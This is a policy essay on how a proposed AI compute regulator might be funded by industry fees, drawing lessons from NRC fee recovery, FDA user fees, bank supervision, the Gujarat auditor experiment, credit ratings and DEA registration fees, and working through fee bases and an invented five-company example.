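Much of this work has no obvious private customer. Some of it does, but Congress or the commissioners thought the customer could not or should not pay in full. Without the advanced-reactor items, today's reactor owners would unfairly be paying the NRC to prepare for their future competitors. A compute regulator would have similar work, such as tracing smuggled chips or writing rules for hardware that no registered firm yet owns. Charging registered firms for all of it would give them a legitimate grievance to take to Congress.

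The NRC also recovers the cost of some inspections through the annual fees that all licensees share, instead of billing the company inspected. This applies to inspections triggered by the agency's own investigators and to non-routine inspections that follow a third party's allegation. This seems a sensible rule to copy. If the NRC billed the company for these inspections, an employee who reported a fault would add to the employer's bill at $337 an hour, and the agency would appear to profit from its own suspicions.

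### Why licensees cannot withhold the money

Congress sets the NRC's total budget before the agency calculates its fees, so a licensee cannot cut the agency's funding by refusing to cooperate. A company that does not pay risks losing its licence. If a company withdraws an application, the NRC loses the service fees but can recover the cost through annual fees. The estimate for service fees fell by $17.2 million in 2026, partly because the NRC had finished some large reviews and partly because of the government shutdown. Annual fees rose by $27.2 million to cover that gap and the growth in the budget.

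Licensees can still press Congress for a smaller budget, and they share an interest in doing so. A $10 million cut in general reactor work would save about $105,000 per reactor. Constellation, the largest operator, runs 21 of the 95 reactors, so it would save about $2.2 million. It pays roughly $117 million a year in annual reactor fees, or a seventh of all the fees the NRC recovers. That is a large share for one company to pay when the agency has more than 2,400 licensees.

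Commenters complained about the size of the NRC's budget in several of the ten submissions on the 2026 rule. Several companies also wanted the agency to use money left over from earlier years to lower their fees. The NRC replied that it could do this only if Congress directed it to.

The system also has a drawback when reactors close, because fewer owners are left to share the cost of research and rule-writing. Thirteen American reactors closed between 2013 and 2022. The reverse happened in 2026, when the Palisades plant in Michigan rejoined the operating reactors after a shutdown. Without Palisades, owners would have paid about $5.61 million for each of the other 94 reactors to cover the same $527.6 million, or $59,000 more per reactor than they did.

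Smaller licensees, by contrast, faced higher fees. Connecticut took over the licensing of radioactive materials within its borders, which left the NRC with about 100 fewer licensees and contributed to a fee increase for every remaining category of materials user. The NRC now has only one commercial uranium recovery licensee, because states regulate most of the others. The commissioners moved some of the uranium recovery programme's cost to taxpayers, but this licensee's fee still rose from $27,700 to $50,300.

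The 2019 act limits this for reactors by requiring that, as far as practicable, each reactor's annual fee not exceed its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, now $6.537 million. If the cost stayed at $527.6 million, the fee would exceed that cap once the number of reactors fell to 80. Congress would then have to cut the budget or let taxpayers pay more. A compute regulator could reach that point much sooner, because with five equal payers, losing one would raise the others' bills by a quarter.

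### Complaints about slow reviews and fee caps

The best-known complaint about the NRC's fees is that hourly billing rewards slow work. President Trump made it in the opening section of Executive Order 14300, which links the agency's long reviews to the fees it earns from them.

The NRC cannot enlarge its budget by taking longer over reviews, which weakens the accusation that it gains from delay. An extra hour billed to an applicant mainly reduces the annual fees that other licensees owe. In 2026 the NRC reported that it had greatly sped up its reviews of licence renewals. Partly for that reason, expected service fees from the reactor group fell by $15.5 million, and the remaining costs moved into the annual fee.

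Hourly billing has two drawbacks. The NRC decides how many questions to ask, but the applicant pays for the time, so the agency has little financial reason to hurry. Existing reactor owners can also gain slightly when the NRC spends longer on a rival's application, because the rival's payments reduce their annual fees. This second problem could matter more in AI than in nuclear power, because AI is a young industry where new firms may want to challenge the leaders.

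The fee caps, which took effect on 1 October 2026, address the first problem. The NRC has published a maximum charge for each type of application, and it must set a lower one where an application looks simpler. The cap for a combined licence to build and run a reactor, with no earlier approvals to rely on, is $30.1 million, or $14.6 million for an advanced reactor. Since the NRC calculates each cap from staff hours and contractors' costs, the two caps together imply about 85,000 hours of staff time, or a year's work for about 57 people, and $1.5 million for contractors.

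The NRC can raise a cap only for what it calls applicant failure. The failure must have been within a diligent applicant's control, must not have been caused by the NRC, and must lead to substantial delay or significantly more work. A government shutdown does not qualify by itself. If a review exceeds its cap for any other reason, the NRC has to finish the work without charging the extra cost to the applicant or other licensees, so in practice taxpayers cover it. The agency also plans to set fixed deadlines and says it would stop charging an applicant once a deadline passed.

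Some commenters on the rule feared that the caps would make staff reluctant to do work that might exceed them. They also thought applicants might delay, because the NRC could no longer bill them for every extra hour. The NRC rejected both concerns and argued that the caps would push its staff to find serious safety problems early.

The caps are only two months old, so it is too soon to know who is right. An overrun should not leave the NRC short of money, because Congress has already approved the total budget. The pressure is more likely to come from managers who do not want to explain why a review exceeded its cap. An engineer who notices something odd near the end of a review may hesitate to ask for another analysis. A compute regulator could reduce this risk by letting staff exceed a cap for a documented safety reason and covering the difference with public money.

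Resources also appear to be tightening outside licensing. For 2026 the NRC reduced the resources for reactor oversight by streamlining work such as supplier inspections and evaluations of plant events. It cut research on external hazards and on computer codes for risk analysis, but spent more on contracts for other research, including work on steam generators and cybersecurity. Even so, the annual fee per reactor rose by 4.4%, partly to pay for construction for an office move. The NRC describes the reductions as efficiencies, and its budget figures alone are not enough to determine whether safety has suffered.

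### Losing staff while the budget grew

The NRC's funding has been much more secure than its workforce. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the NRC had lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. The NRC's budget rose by $27.4 million in fiscal year 2026, so lack of money was not the main reason for the losses.

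The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC power to hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award larger bonuses. In two years the NRC awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people and did not use the other two powers. NRC officials told GAO that they had been reorganising the agency and first needed to finish a workforce planning tool, which they had postponed several times. The officials and most of the outsiders GAO interviewed were unsure whether the new powers would be enough. A compute regulator could have the same trouble, even with generous fees and special hiring powers, if experienced people do not want to stay or managers are slow to replace them.

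### Presidential control

The White House also tightened its hold on the agency. Executive Order 14300 capped fees, and NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reported that it also called for a "wholesale revision" of safety regulations in coordination with the White House, along with staff cuts and a review of some radiation standards. Nuclear industry executives stood beside Trump as he signed it, including one from a company whose reactor design the NRC had rejected for lack of information about possible accidents.

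On 13 June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. Hanson's term ran until 2029, and the law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The White House gave no reason in its email. A spokeswoman later told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". No president had fired an NRC commissioner since the agency began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

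Some people who wanted faster licensing were displeased. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that promotes nuclear technology, warned that arbitrary removals could delay new reactors by making regulation less certain. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, told E&E News (*Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency’s leadership*) that the NRC badly needed reform, but reform would probably fail if it revived partisan conflict over nuclear energy.

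The administration also gained influence over the fees. The NRC submitted its 2026 fee rule to the White House's regulatory review office, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026). Congress had required the agency to recover its costs, but White House officials could now review how it proposed to do so. The president had already ordered one major change in the method.

The Supreme Court then removed most of the remaining legal protection. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the Court held that Congress could not stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had supported the independence of many federal commissions. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history.

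Lawyers differ slightly over what this means for the NRC. In The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), the law professor Jud Mathews argues that the NRC is now an ordinary executive agency under direct presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious. It says that the Court ruled only on the Federal Trade Commission and that similar protections elsewhere now look precarious. Mathews's reading seems safer to plan around, because the Court treated issuing binding rules and deciding cases against private parties as executive power, and the NRC does both.

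Mathews also argues that nuclear accidents have become more likely, unless the NRC, the nuclear industry, its insurers and Congress do more to prevent them. This is a judgement about institutions, and no accident record exists yet to test it. But his mechanism is plausible. A president who wants more reactors quickly can press commissioners who fear for their jobs. Companies that have long relied on the NRC to catch problems may also lack the skill or habit of doing so themselves. The NRC must still follow its safety statutes, and courts can overturn a licence that violates them, though usually only after the agency has granted it.

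Trump could replace the NRC's leaders and redirect their work without cutting the $818.8 million the agency collects. Fee recovery gives a regulator some protection against funding shortages, but it does not protect an official who could lose their job for refusing a licence. The recent AI bills would put their regulators inside the Commerce Department, where senior officials already answer to the president, so generous fees would not make those regulators independent either.

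Congress can still slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present for an agency to act, or requiring more than a bare majority to approve a decision. If the law also reserved some seats for the other party, requiring a larger majority could force the president's appointees to win at least one of that party's votes. But such rules can also stop an agency from working. Stein told E&E News that the NRC slows down when it has only three commissioners from different parties, because any one of them can prevent a vote by staying away. Congress might therefore require a larger majority for a compute regulator to approve a risky training run or weaken a safety rule, but let a single official order an urgent inspection.

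## Evidence on whether paying the overseer buys leniency

Companies that pay for their own oversight sometimes get easier treatment, but a lot depends on the terms of payment. Researchers have studied banks that fund their supervisors, drug companies that fund the review of their products, and factories and bond issuers that hire their own auditors and raters. Four terms seem to matter most: whether a company can leave regulation altogether, whether it can switch to a different overseer, whether it can bargain over the overseer's targets, and whether it pays more, or pays at all, only when the decision goes its way.

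The evidence is strongest on firms choosing their own overseer, and includes a randomised experiment. There is much less evidence on public inspectorates that charge compulsory fees and have no rival, the kind of body Congress would probably set up to regulate compute.

### Washington Mutual and its supervisor

Washington Mutual (WaMu), a savings bank with more than $188 billion in deposits, collapsed in September 2008 after years of risky mortgage lending. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). According to the U.S. Treasury, OTS received no money from Congress and was funded mainly by fees on the savings banks it oversaw and their parent companies. WaMu paid more than any other bank, between 12% and 15% of the agency's budget, according to *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*, an InvestmentNews report on a Senate inquiry.

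*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the Senate investigators' final report, records that OTS repeatedly found serious problems with WaMu's lending, appraisals and risk management from 2004 to 2008. WaMu promised to fix them and did not, but OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars. OTS also resisted examinations by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured WaMu's deposits and stood to lose money if the bank failed. The investigators concluded that OTS treated banks as "constituents" and that its own examiners were demoralised. More skilled examiners would have made little difference, because their superiors would not act on what examiners already found.

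Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the inquiry, called the fees a clear conflict of interest. WaMu's share of the budget is probably only part of the explanation, because WaMu could also have taken its fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) by applying to become a national bank. Countrywide, another large mortgage lender, moved the other way, from the OCC to OTS, in March 2007. Constellation pays a similar share of the NRC's fees, about a seventh, but no other agency can license its reactors, and if Constellation closed one, the NRC could recover the money from its other licensees.

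WaMu is also a single case, which the investigators chose because the bank had failed. Nobody can observe how OTS would have treated the bank if Congress had funded the agency. Supervisors can also be lenient when no fee is at stake. The Federal Reserve did not depend on fees from Citigroup, yet Citigroup needed a government rescue in 2008.

### Banks that can change supervisor

An American bank chooses its supervisor by choosing its charter. The OCC supervises national banks and charges them fees. State regulators supervise and charge state banks. Either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve also supervises each state bank, but generally doesn't charge for examinations. The OCC and state regulators therefore gain income when a bank takes their charter and lose it when the bank leaves.

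*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) found that banks get better ratings from their supervisors after they switch charters. Banks might switch when their condition is about to improve, so simply comparing ratings before and after would prove little. Rezende therefore used differences in the fees that chartering authorities charge, because a lower fee elsewhere gives a bank a reason to switch that may be unrelated to its health. This method would fail if authorities with higher fees also rated banks differently for some other reason, but it is much better than the simple comparison.

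Ratings improved a lot whether banks switched to national charters or to state ones. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched failed more often, so their new supervisors had probably rated them too generously. Rezende thinks the results fit regulators competing for banks by rating newcomers better than similar banks they already supervise.

Some banks switch charters for reasons other than leniency. Most charter changes since the financial crisis have involved small banks moving from national to state charters. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor, told the Richmond Fed that a small bank is more likely to get a phone call answered by a state regulator than by the OCC. To try to stop the worst cases without ending the choice of charter, Congress passed a law in 2010 that generally bars a bank under a serious enforcement order from switching if its current supervisor objects. The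 law also abolished OTS. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explains the procedures for the restriction.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares state and federal examiners who take turns at the same state bank, on a 12- or 18-month cycle that the law fixes in advance. A bank cannot time its examinations to get the more lenient examiners, and differences between banks matter much less because the comparison is within each bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered 1996 to 2010 and included state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better on a five-point scale where 1 is best.

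Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and the state examiners then reversed some of the downgrades. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. The states collect fees from these banks and the federal examiners do not, which might explain the gap, but these findings do not show that the fees caused it.

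In a 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal and colleagues thought that industry capture and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences among states. In the final version (2014), they attributed the gap between state and federal examiners to the weight states give to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for corruption as an explanation. A state examiner may go easy on a bank because the town depends on its loans, whoever pays the examiner. A compute regulator could face similar pressure if its government wants the country's AI companies to win.

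### Drug companies that negotiate review targets

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no rival in the United States, so drug companies cannot shop for an easier reviewer, but they do bargain with it. Until 1992 the agency had no time limits for reviewing new drugs, and companies and patient groups complained that it was slow. That year the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) let the FDA charge companies, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for 90% of its reviews. The limit was six months for priority drugs and, for most others, 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. An applicant owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the company is not paying for a favourable decision. However, the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed its targets.

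Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the best-known study of these deadlines in 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Carpenter corrected the figures after the FDA objected to the data, as KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, meaning a withdrawal or the FDA's strongest warning label, compared with 5% of the other 226 drugs. Those percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases could change the result considerably.

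FDA officials said they could not reproduce the original numbers. One of them said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Yet only 88 of the 314 drugs in the corrected data fell into that group, so the two sides seem to have defined "just before" differently.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) revisited the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first checked whether the deadlines changed the timing of decisions, using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For a priority drug still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. The drop matters as well as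 the rise, because the agency had less reason to hurry once a review was late.

They then looked at the safety of 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, adjusting for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later getting the strongest warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The withdrawal estimate deserves less weight because withdrawals are rare. The FDA did not assign drugs to approval dates at random, and reviewing a drug with troubling data may take all the time available. The adjustments reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

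Reviewers may rush approvals before a deadline even when no money depends on it. A later international study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), found that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, without any explicit quota or incentive. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, when an even spread would give about 8%. Drugs approved before these informal deadlines were linked to more hospitalisations and deaths. Reviewers seem to hurry before any prominent date, and fees make this worse if the payers help to choose the date and the agency loses money by missing it.

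Supporters of the drug fees answer that faster review also saves lives. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that PDUFA's faster approvals saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the extreme upper bound on years lost to drugs that were later withdrawn at about 56,000.

That bound now looks too low, because it relied on injuries reported to the FDA and many are never reported. Researchers who used patient records estimated far more harm from Vioxx alone, a painkiller its maker withdrew in 2004. Their figures imply about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths in the United States. At 16 years of life lost per death, even the lower number comes to more than 600,000 years. An FDA official dismissed the estimate as a mathematical model built on assumptions, and it is unclear whether the agency would have rejected Vioxx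 without user fees. The overall balance therefore remains uncertain and can depend on a single drug.

The benefits came from hiring more reviewers and holding them to a schedule, and Congress could have paid for both from general taxation. The estimate by Philipson and colleagues is a good argument for a well-staffed agency that decides promptly, but a much weaker one for letting applicants negotiate the schedule.

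The negotiations recur every five years, when the fee law expires. On 26 March 2026, FDA staff discussed the draft wording of the next set of commitments with the industry's two main trade groups, whose delegates included people from Amgen, Pfizer, Vertex and Bayer (FDA, 2026). Patient and consumer groups had a separate series of meetings. At the seventh, a half-hour call in May, FDA staff confirmed that the negotiations with industry had ended.

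Industry won at least one visible change. The administration had wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials abroad. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported in April that the draft deal instead cut fees by $2 million for companies that ran them at home. The August proposal kept a discount of half the application fee, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The dispute was over industrial policy and had little to do with drug safety, but it gives some idea of the payers' bargaining power. The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires in September 2027, and if Congress has not renewed it by then, the agency will have to find other money for its reviewers.

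The same proposal includes a sensible way to relieve deadline pressure: if a factory inspection finds problems that might block approval, the FDA could extend its target date once, by three months, while the company responds. A separate rule lets the agency collect fees only if Congress keeps public funding above a set baseline, which the American Action Forum calls a key guardrail. The baseline stops fees from replacing tax money, but the companies still take part when the FDA sets its targets.

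### Factories that hire their own auditors

The best evidence on any of these questions comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, took readings and sent a report to the state pollution regulator.

The rules already required auditors to have technical qualifications and to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not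 taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years at 473 plants. They randomly put about half the plants under new rules and left the rest as they were. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
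- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each auditor's reading for a pollutant with the repeat reading, or back-check:

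error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged the errors across pollutants. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles from boilers. Back-checks at the same plants found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but only 19% belonged there. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

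The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants they were assigned to under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting remained. Auditors put 39% of the plants under the new rules just below the particle limit, while the back-checks put 14% there.

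Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had good reason to respond because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10% of the plants in the sample. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never punished violations.

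Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or back-checks. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win business. This seems right, and is a reason to be wary of copying only the cheapest part. The money in the central fund also came from research funding. A fund that collected compulsory fees from the plants would probably work much the same way, but the experiment did not test one.

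### Bond issuers that pay for their ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays them. A borrower that expects a poor rating from one agency can try another. Some fees once depended on the agency getting the job, so an agency could lose money by giving a borrower an honest preliminary opinion. In 2008, New York's attorney general sought to end that arrangement through an agreement that required payment upfront.

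The research on credit ratings provides weaker causal evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigns raters at random. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Duflo and colleagues cite both 2011 studies as signs that the conflict of interest is real.

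As in the Gujarat audits, a rating agency's client chooses who judges it and can hire the same agency again. Upfront payment removes the reward for one favourable rating, but an agency that wants the next contract still has a reason to please the client.

### Which of these terms would apply to compute

Congress could avoid most of these terms when designing a public compute regulator. It would find this harder with private auditors or a voluntary industry body modeled on FINRA.

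| Arrangement | Can a firm leave? | Can it choose its overseer? | Can it bargain over targets? | Does it pay for a favourable result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public regulator with compulsory fees | Only by moving its computing abroad | No | Yes, if the fee law expires regularly | No |
| Voluntary industry body | Yes, by resigning | Only if there are rival bodies | Yes, through the board | Not directly |
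| Auditor that the developer hires | Not if the law requires an audit | Yes | Yes, over scope and price | Indirectly, through repeat work |
| Auditor that the regulator assigns and pays | Not if the law requires an audit | No | Much less | No |

None of the bank, drug or audit studies measures what happens when a firm can move its business to another country, so any view of that risk rests on rough reasoning. A company cannot easily move a working data centre, but it can build the next one abroad or rent capacity there. Avoiding the fee would hardly justify doing so. If five companies split a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year. A site with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each holds $3 billion of hardware. If the chips last five years, a one-month stoppage wastes about $50 million of their value, more than twice the annual fee.

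A threat to leave would therefore be more credible in response to strict inspection than to a high fee. The threat would also influence ministers who want data centres at home, even if the regulator could recover the lost fees from the remaining firms. Export controls can block the move to some countries. A stronger protection would be to make companies declare and verify the training of any model they sell in the United States, wherever they trained it. Foreign drug makers similarly accept FDA review because they want to sell to American patients.

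It looks easier to prevent companies from choosing their overseer. The main bills in Congress would each create a single regulator, so a company would have no second federal agency to turn to. But companies could regain a choice if the law let them satisfy the same requirement in different ways, for example by passing either a government inspection or a private audit. They would presumably pick whichever they expected to go better, which could give private auditors a reason to be lenient.

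The most likely problem for a public regulator that depends on fees is bargaining over targets. The June 2026 House draft would have let its testing centre's fees expire after three years, an even shorter cycle than the FDA's. The regulator would have to ask for renewal, and companies could offer their support in exchange for faster approvals or fewer inspections. Asking companies how long a review takes is reasonable, but Congress should set the target and not make their payment conditional on it. The regulator also needs a target for accuracy, such as the share of accepted declarations that hold up when a second team checks them. A deadline alone would reward staff for accepting doubtful explanations of missing compute in the last week of a review.

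Payment for favourable decisions should be the easiest risk to rule out, if Congress keeps the regulator's income separate from arrangements like the government's planned share of chip sales to China.

The White House's requirement that frontier developers hire external safety auditors comes closest to Gujarat's old system. Even with the safeguards in the July FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own auditors. Gujarat's audit reports were badly wrong even though its system also had safeguards.

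Some of the Gujarat reforms would transfer well. A second team could back-check auditors by recounting the chips in a sample of data centres, or by rerunning part of a declared training job and comparing the results. Judgements about whether a model is safe would be harder to score, since there may be no agreed correct answer. Paying auditors for accuracy could then reward them for agreeing with the second team.

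Random assignment would also have less effect among so few firms. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. With four qualified auditors and five developers, an auditor would have a one-in-four chance of drawing the same developer again the next year, and could expect to audit all five before long. An auditor might stay friendly with every developer to win consulting work, even if developers could not choose their official auditor. The regulator would need to restrict consulting as well as assign the audits.

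## Setting a fee on compute: base, formula and safeguards

If Congress decides that AI companies should pay for a compute regulator, it must also choose the fee's base, the quantity that determines each company's bill, such as the number of chips it owns. The choice is awkward because the most natural base is also what the regulator is trying to count, and a company that pays by the chip can save money by reporting fewer chips.

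### Five possible bases

| Base | What it measures | How a company could game it | Does it reward under-declaring to the registry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips registered | The number of chips, whatever their speed | Buy fewer, faster chips, or leave out spares | Yes |
| Total processing capacity | The operations a second that all the chips could perform | Leave out spares, or dispute how the regulator rates a chip | Yes |
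| Electrical power | The size of a site, including cooling and ordinary computers | Generate power on site, or put chips in another company's building | No, if the readings come from the electricity supplier |
| Revenue | Ability to pay | Book sales through an affiliate, or swap computing time for shares | No |
| Hours of inspection | The work a company causes | Dispute the hours, or keep a site off the registry | Yes, for whole sites |

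A fee based on the number of chips is easy to explain, but "chip" is hard to define. Nvidia's Blackwell processors join two large pieces of silicon in one package, which a regulator could count as one chip or two. Chips also differ so much in speed that a company could replace several old ones with a single new one and pay a lower fee for the same computing power.

Total processing capacity avoids this problem by multiplying the number of chips of each model by that model's speed. It is also closest to what the regulator cares about, because it limits how large a model training run a company could do. The regulator would have to specify how it rates speed, since many chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Manufacturers might also design chips around the rating. After the United States restricted exports of fast chips to China in 2022, Nvidia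 made versions that fell just below the limits.

A capacity fee would probably not tempt many companies to hide chips. If owners paid $105 million a year on 5 million chips, the average would be $21 a chip, and a chip can cost $30,000. A company that hid a whole data centre would more likely be trying to avoid inspection. The fee could do more damage in borderline cases, such as chips that are broken, in storage or on lease to someone else. Finance staff would have a reason to leave these out of the registry, which would become less accurate even if nobody told an outright lie.

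Electricity use is a good basis for a fee in one respect, because the readings come from a supplier with no stake in the fee. But newer chips do more work with the same power, so the fee would fall most heavily on older hardware, which usually concerns the regulator least. A fee on revenue could miss a company that trains an enormous model before it sells anything, and it would charge a large cloud company mostly for services that need no AI inspector.

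The NRC's experience suggests that hourly charges suit licence applications better than inspections. A company could also avoid an inspection charge by keeping a site off the registry.

Capacity seems the best base for the annual fee, as long as the regulator does not rely on the owner's count. The regulator could start from chip makers' sales records, track resales, and compare the result with each site's electricity use. An owner who under-declared would owe several times the missing fees. The regulator could reserve hourly charges for licence applications.

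### An invented regulator with five payers

This example uses an invented regulator that oversees five invented companies. The regulator has 300 staff and costs $150 million a year. Taxpayers provide $45 million and the companies pay the other $105 million in fees.

| Company | Share of capacity | Fee in proportion to capacity ($ million) | The same fee after A leaves ($ million) | Fee with a cap of $22.5 million ($ million) |
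|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 42.00 | – | 22.50 |
| B | 20% | 21.00 | 35.00 | 22.50 |
| C | 15% | 15.75 | 26.25 | 22.50 |
| D | 15% | 15.75 | 26.25 | 22.50 |
| E | 10% | 10.50 | 17.50 | 15.00 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **105.00** | **105.00** | **105.00** |

If each company pays in proportion to its capacity, A provides 28% of the regulator's whole budget, compared with the 15% at most that Washington Mutual provided of its supervisor's. If A left, the other four would have to cover the same $105 million with 60% of the capacity, so their bills would rise by 67%. If A threatened to leave, they would therefore have good reason to join it in asking for gentler inspections.

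The fixed total also gives the companies an interest in each other's honesty. If A hid a quarter of its capacity, its bill would fall from $42 million to $35 million, and its rivals would pay the $7 million difference. They might then report their suspicions, although they may not know how many chips A has.

A cap limits how much the regulator depends on A. With a cap of $22.5 million, the regulator first cuts A's bill to that amount and spreads the excess $19.5 million over the other companies in proportion to their capacity. This pushes B's bill above the cap, so the regulator cuts it too and spreads the excess again. The process ends with four bills of $22.5 million and one of $15 million. The cap cannot go below $21 million, which is what each of the five companies would pay if they split the $105 million equally.

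The cap also removes A's incentive to understate its capacity slightly, because its bill would fall only if it hid more than 25 of its 40 percentage points.

But the cap makes smaller companies cover part of the largest one's share. E's bill rises by 43%, and E pays $1.5 million for each percentage point of capacity it holds, compared with about $560,000 for A. Congress could avoid these increases by covering the $19.5 million from taxes, but that would raise the public share of the budget from 30% to 43% and make the regulator depend more on politicians.

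Even with the cap, the regulator would get 15% of its budget from each of four companies. If A left, the remaining four could pay at most $90 million under the cap, leaving a $15 million gap. A formula can spread the risk among the five payers but cannot add more payers, so the regulator also needs public money and savings.

### Drug registrants who pay by category

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) already runs a large registry paid for by its registrants. Companies that make or distribute controlled drugs must register, as must the doctors and pharmacies that supply them to patients. The DEA uses the registry to stop drugs from being diverted into the illegal market. Congress funded this work from general taxation until a 1992 law required the DEA to recover the full cost through fees, which go into the Diversion Control Fee Account.

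The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Registration and Reregistration Fees for Controlled Substance and List I Chemical Registrants* (2020) set annual fees of $3,699 for manufacturers and $1,850 for distributors. Doctors and pharmacies pay $888 for three years. The fees do not depend on the quantity of drugs a registrant handles, so registrants cannot lower them by under-reporting stock.

The DEA considered charging each category for what it had cost to oversee in the past. That method would have raised fees for addiction treatment programmes by 856%, so the DEA kept the existing ratios between categories, giving up some accuracy for fees that every category could afford. One association objected that distributors were paying too little, because their fees rose by 21% when the past-cost method would have raised them by 117%.

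Category fees work well for more than 1.8 million registrants, none of whom contributes much of the budget. With five large payers, a single category would produce five bills of $21 million, and E would pay as much as A. A flat fee would remove the incentive to under-declare, but it would also ignore differences in size that Congress would probably want to reflect.

The 1992 law did not define the programme that the DEA's fees had to pay for, and the American Medical Association sued. In 1995 a federal appeals court told the DEA to explain which activities it was charging for and let the public comment, but left the fees in force. The agency published its explanation at the end of 1996, and Congress defined the programme in a law signed in December 2004.

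Full cost recovery did not happen automatically either. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2008 that the DEA had not spent fee money on unrelated work in the years reviewed, but had not charged the fee account for all the costs it should have. The DEA raised fees by about a third in 2012 and then did not change them until October 2020, while the opioid epidemic added to its work.

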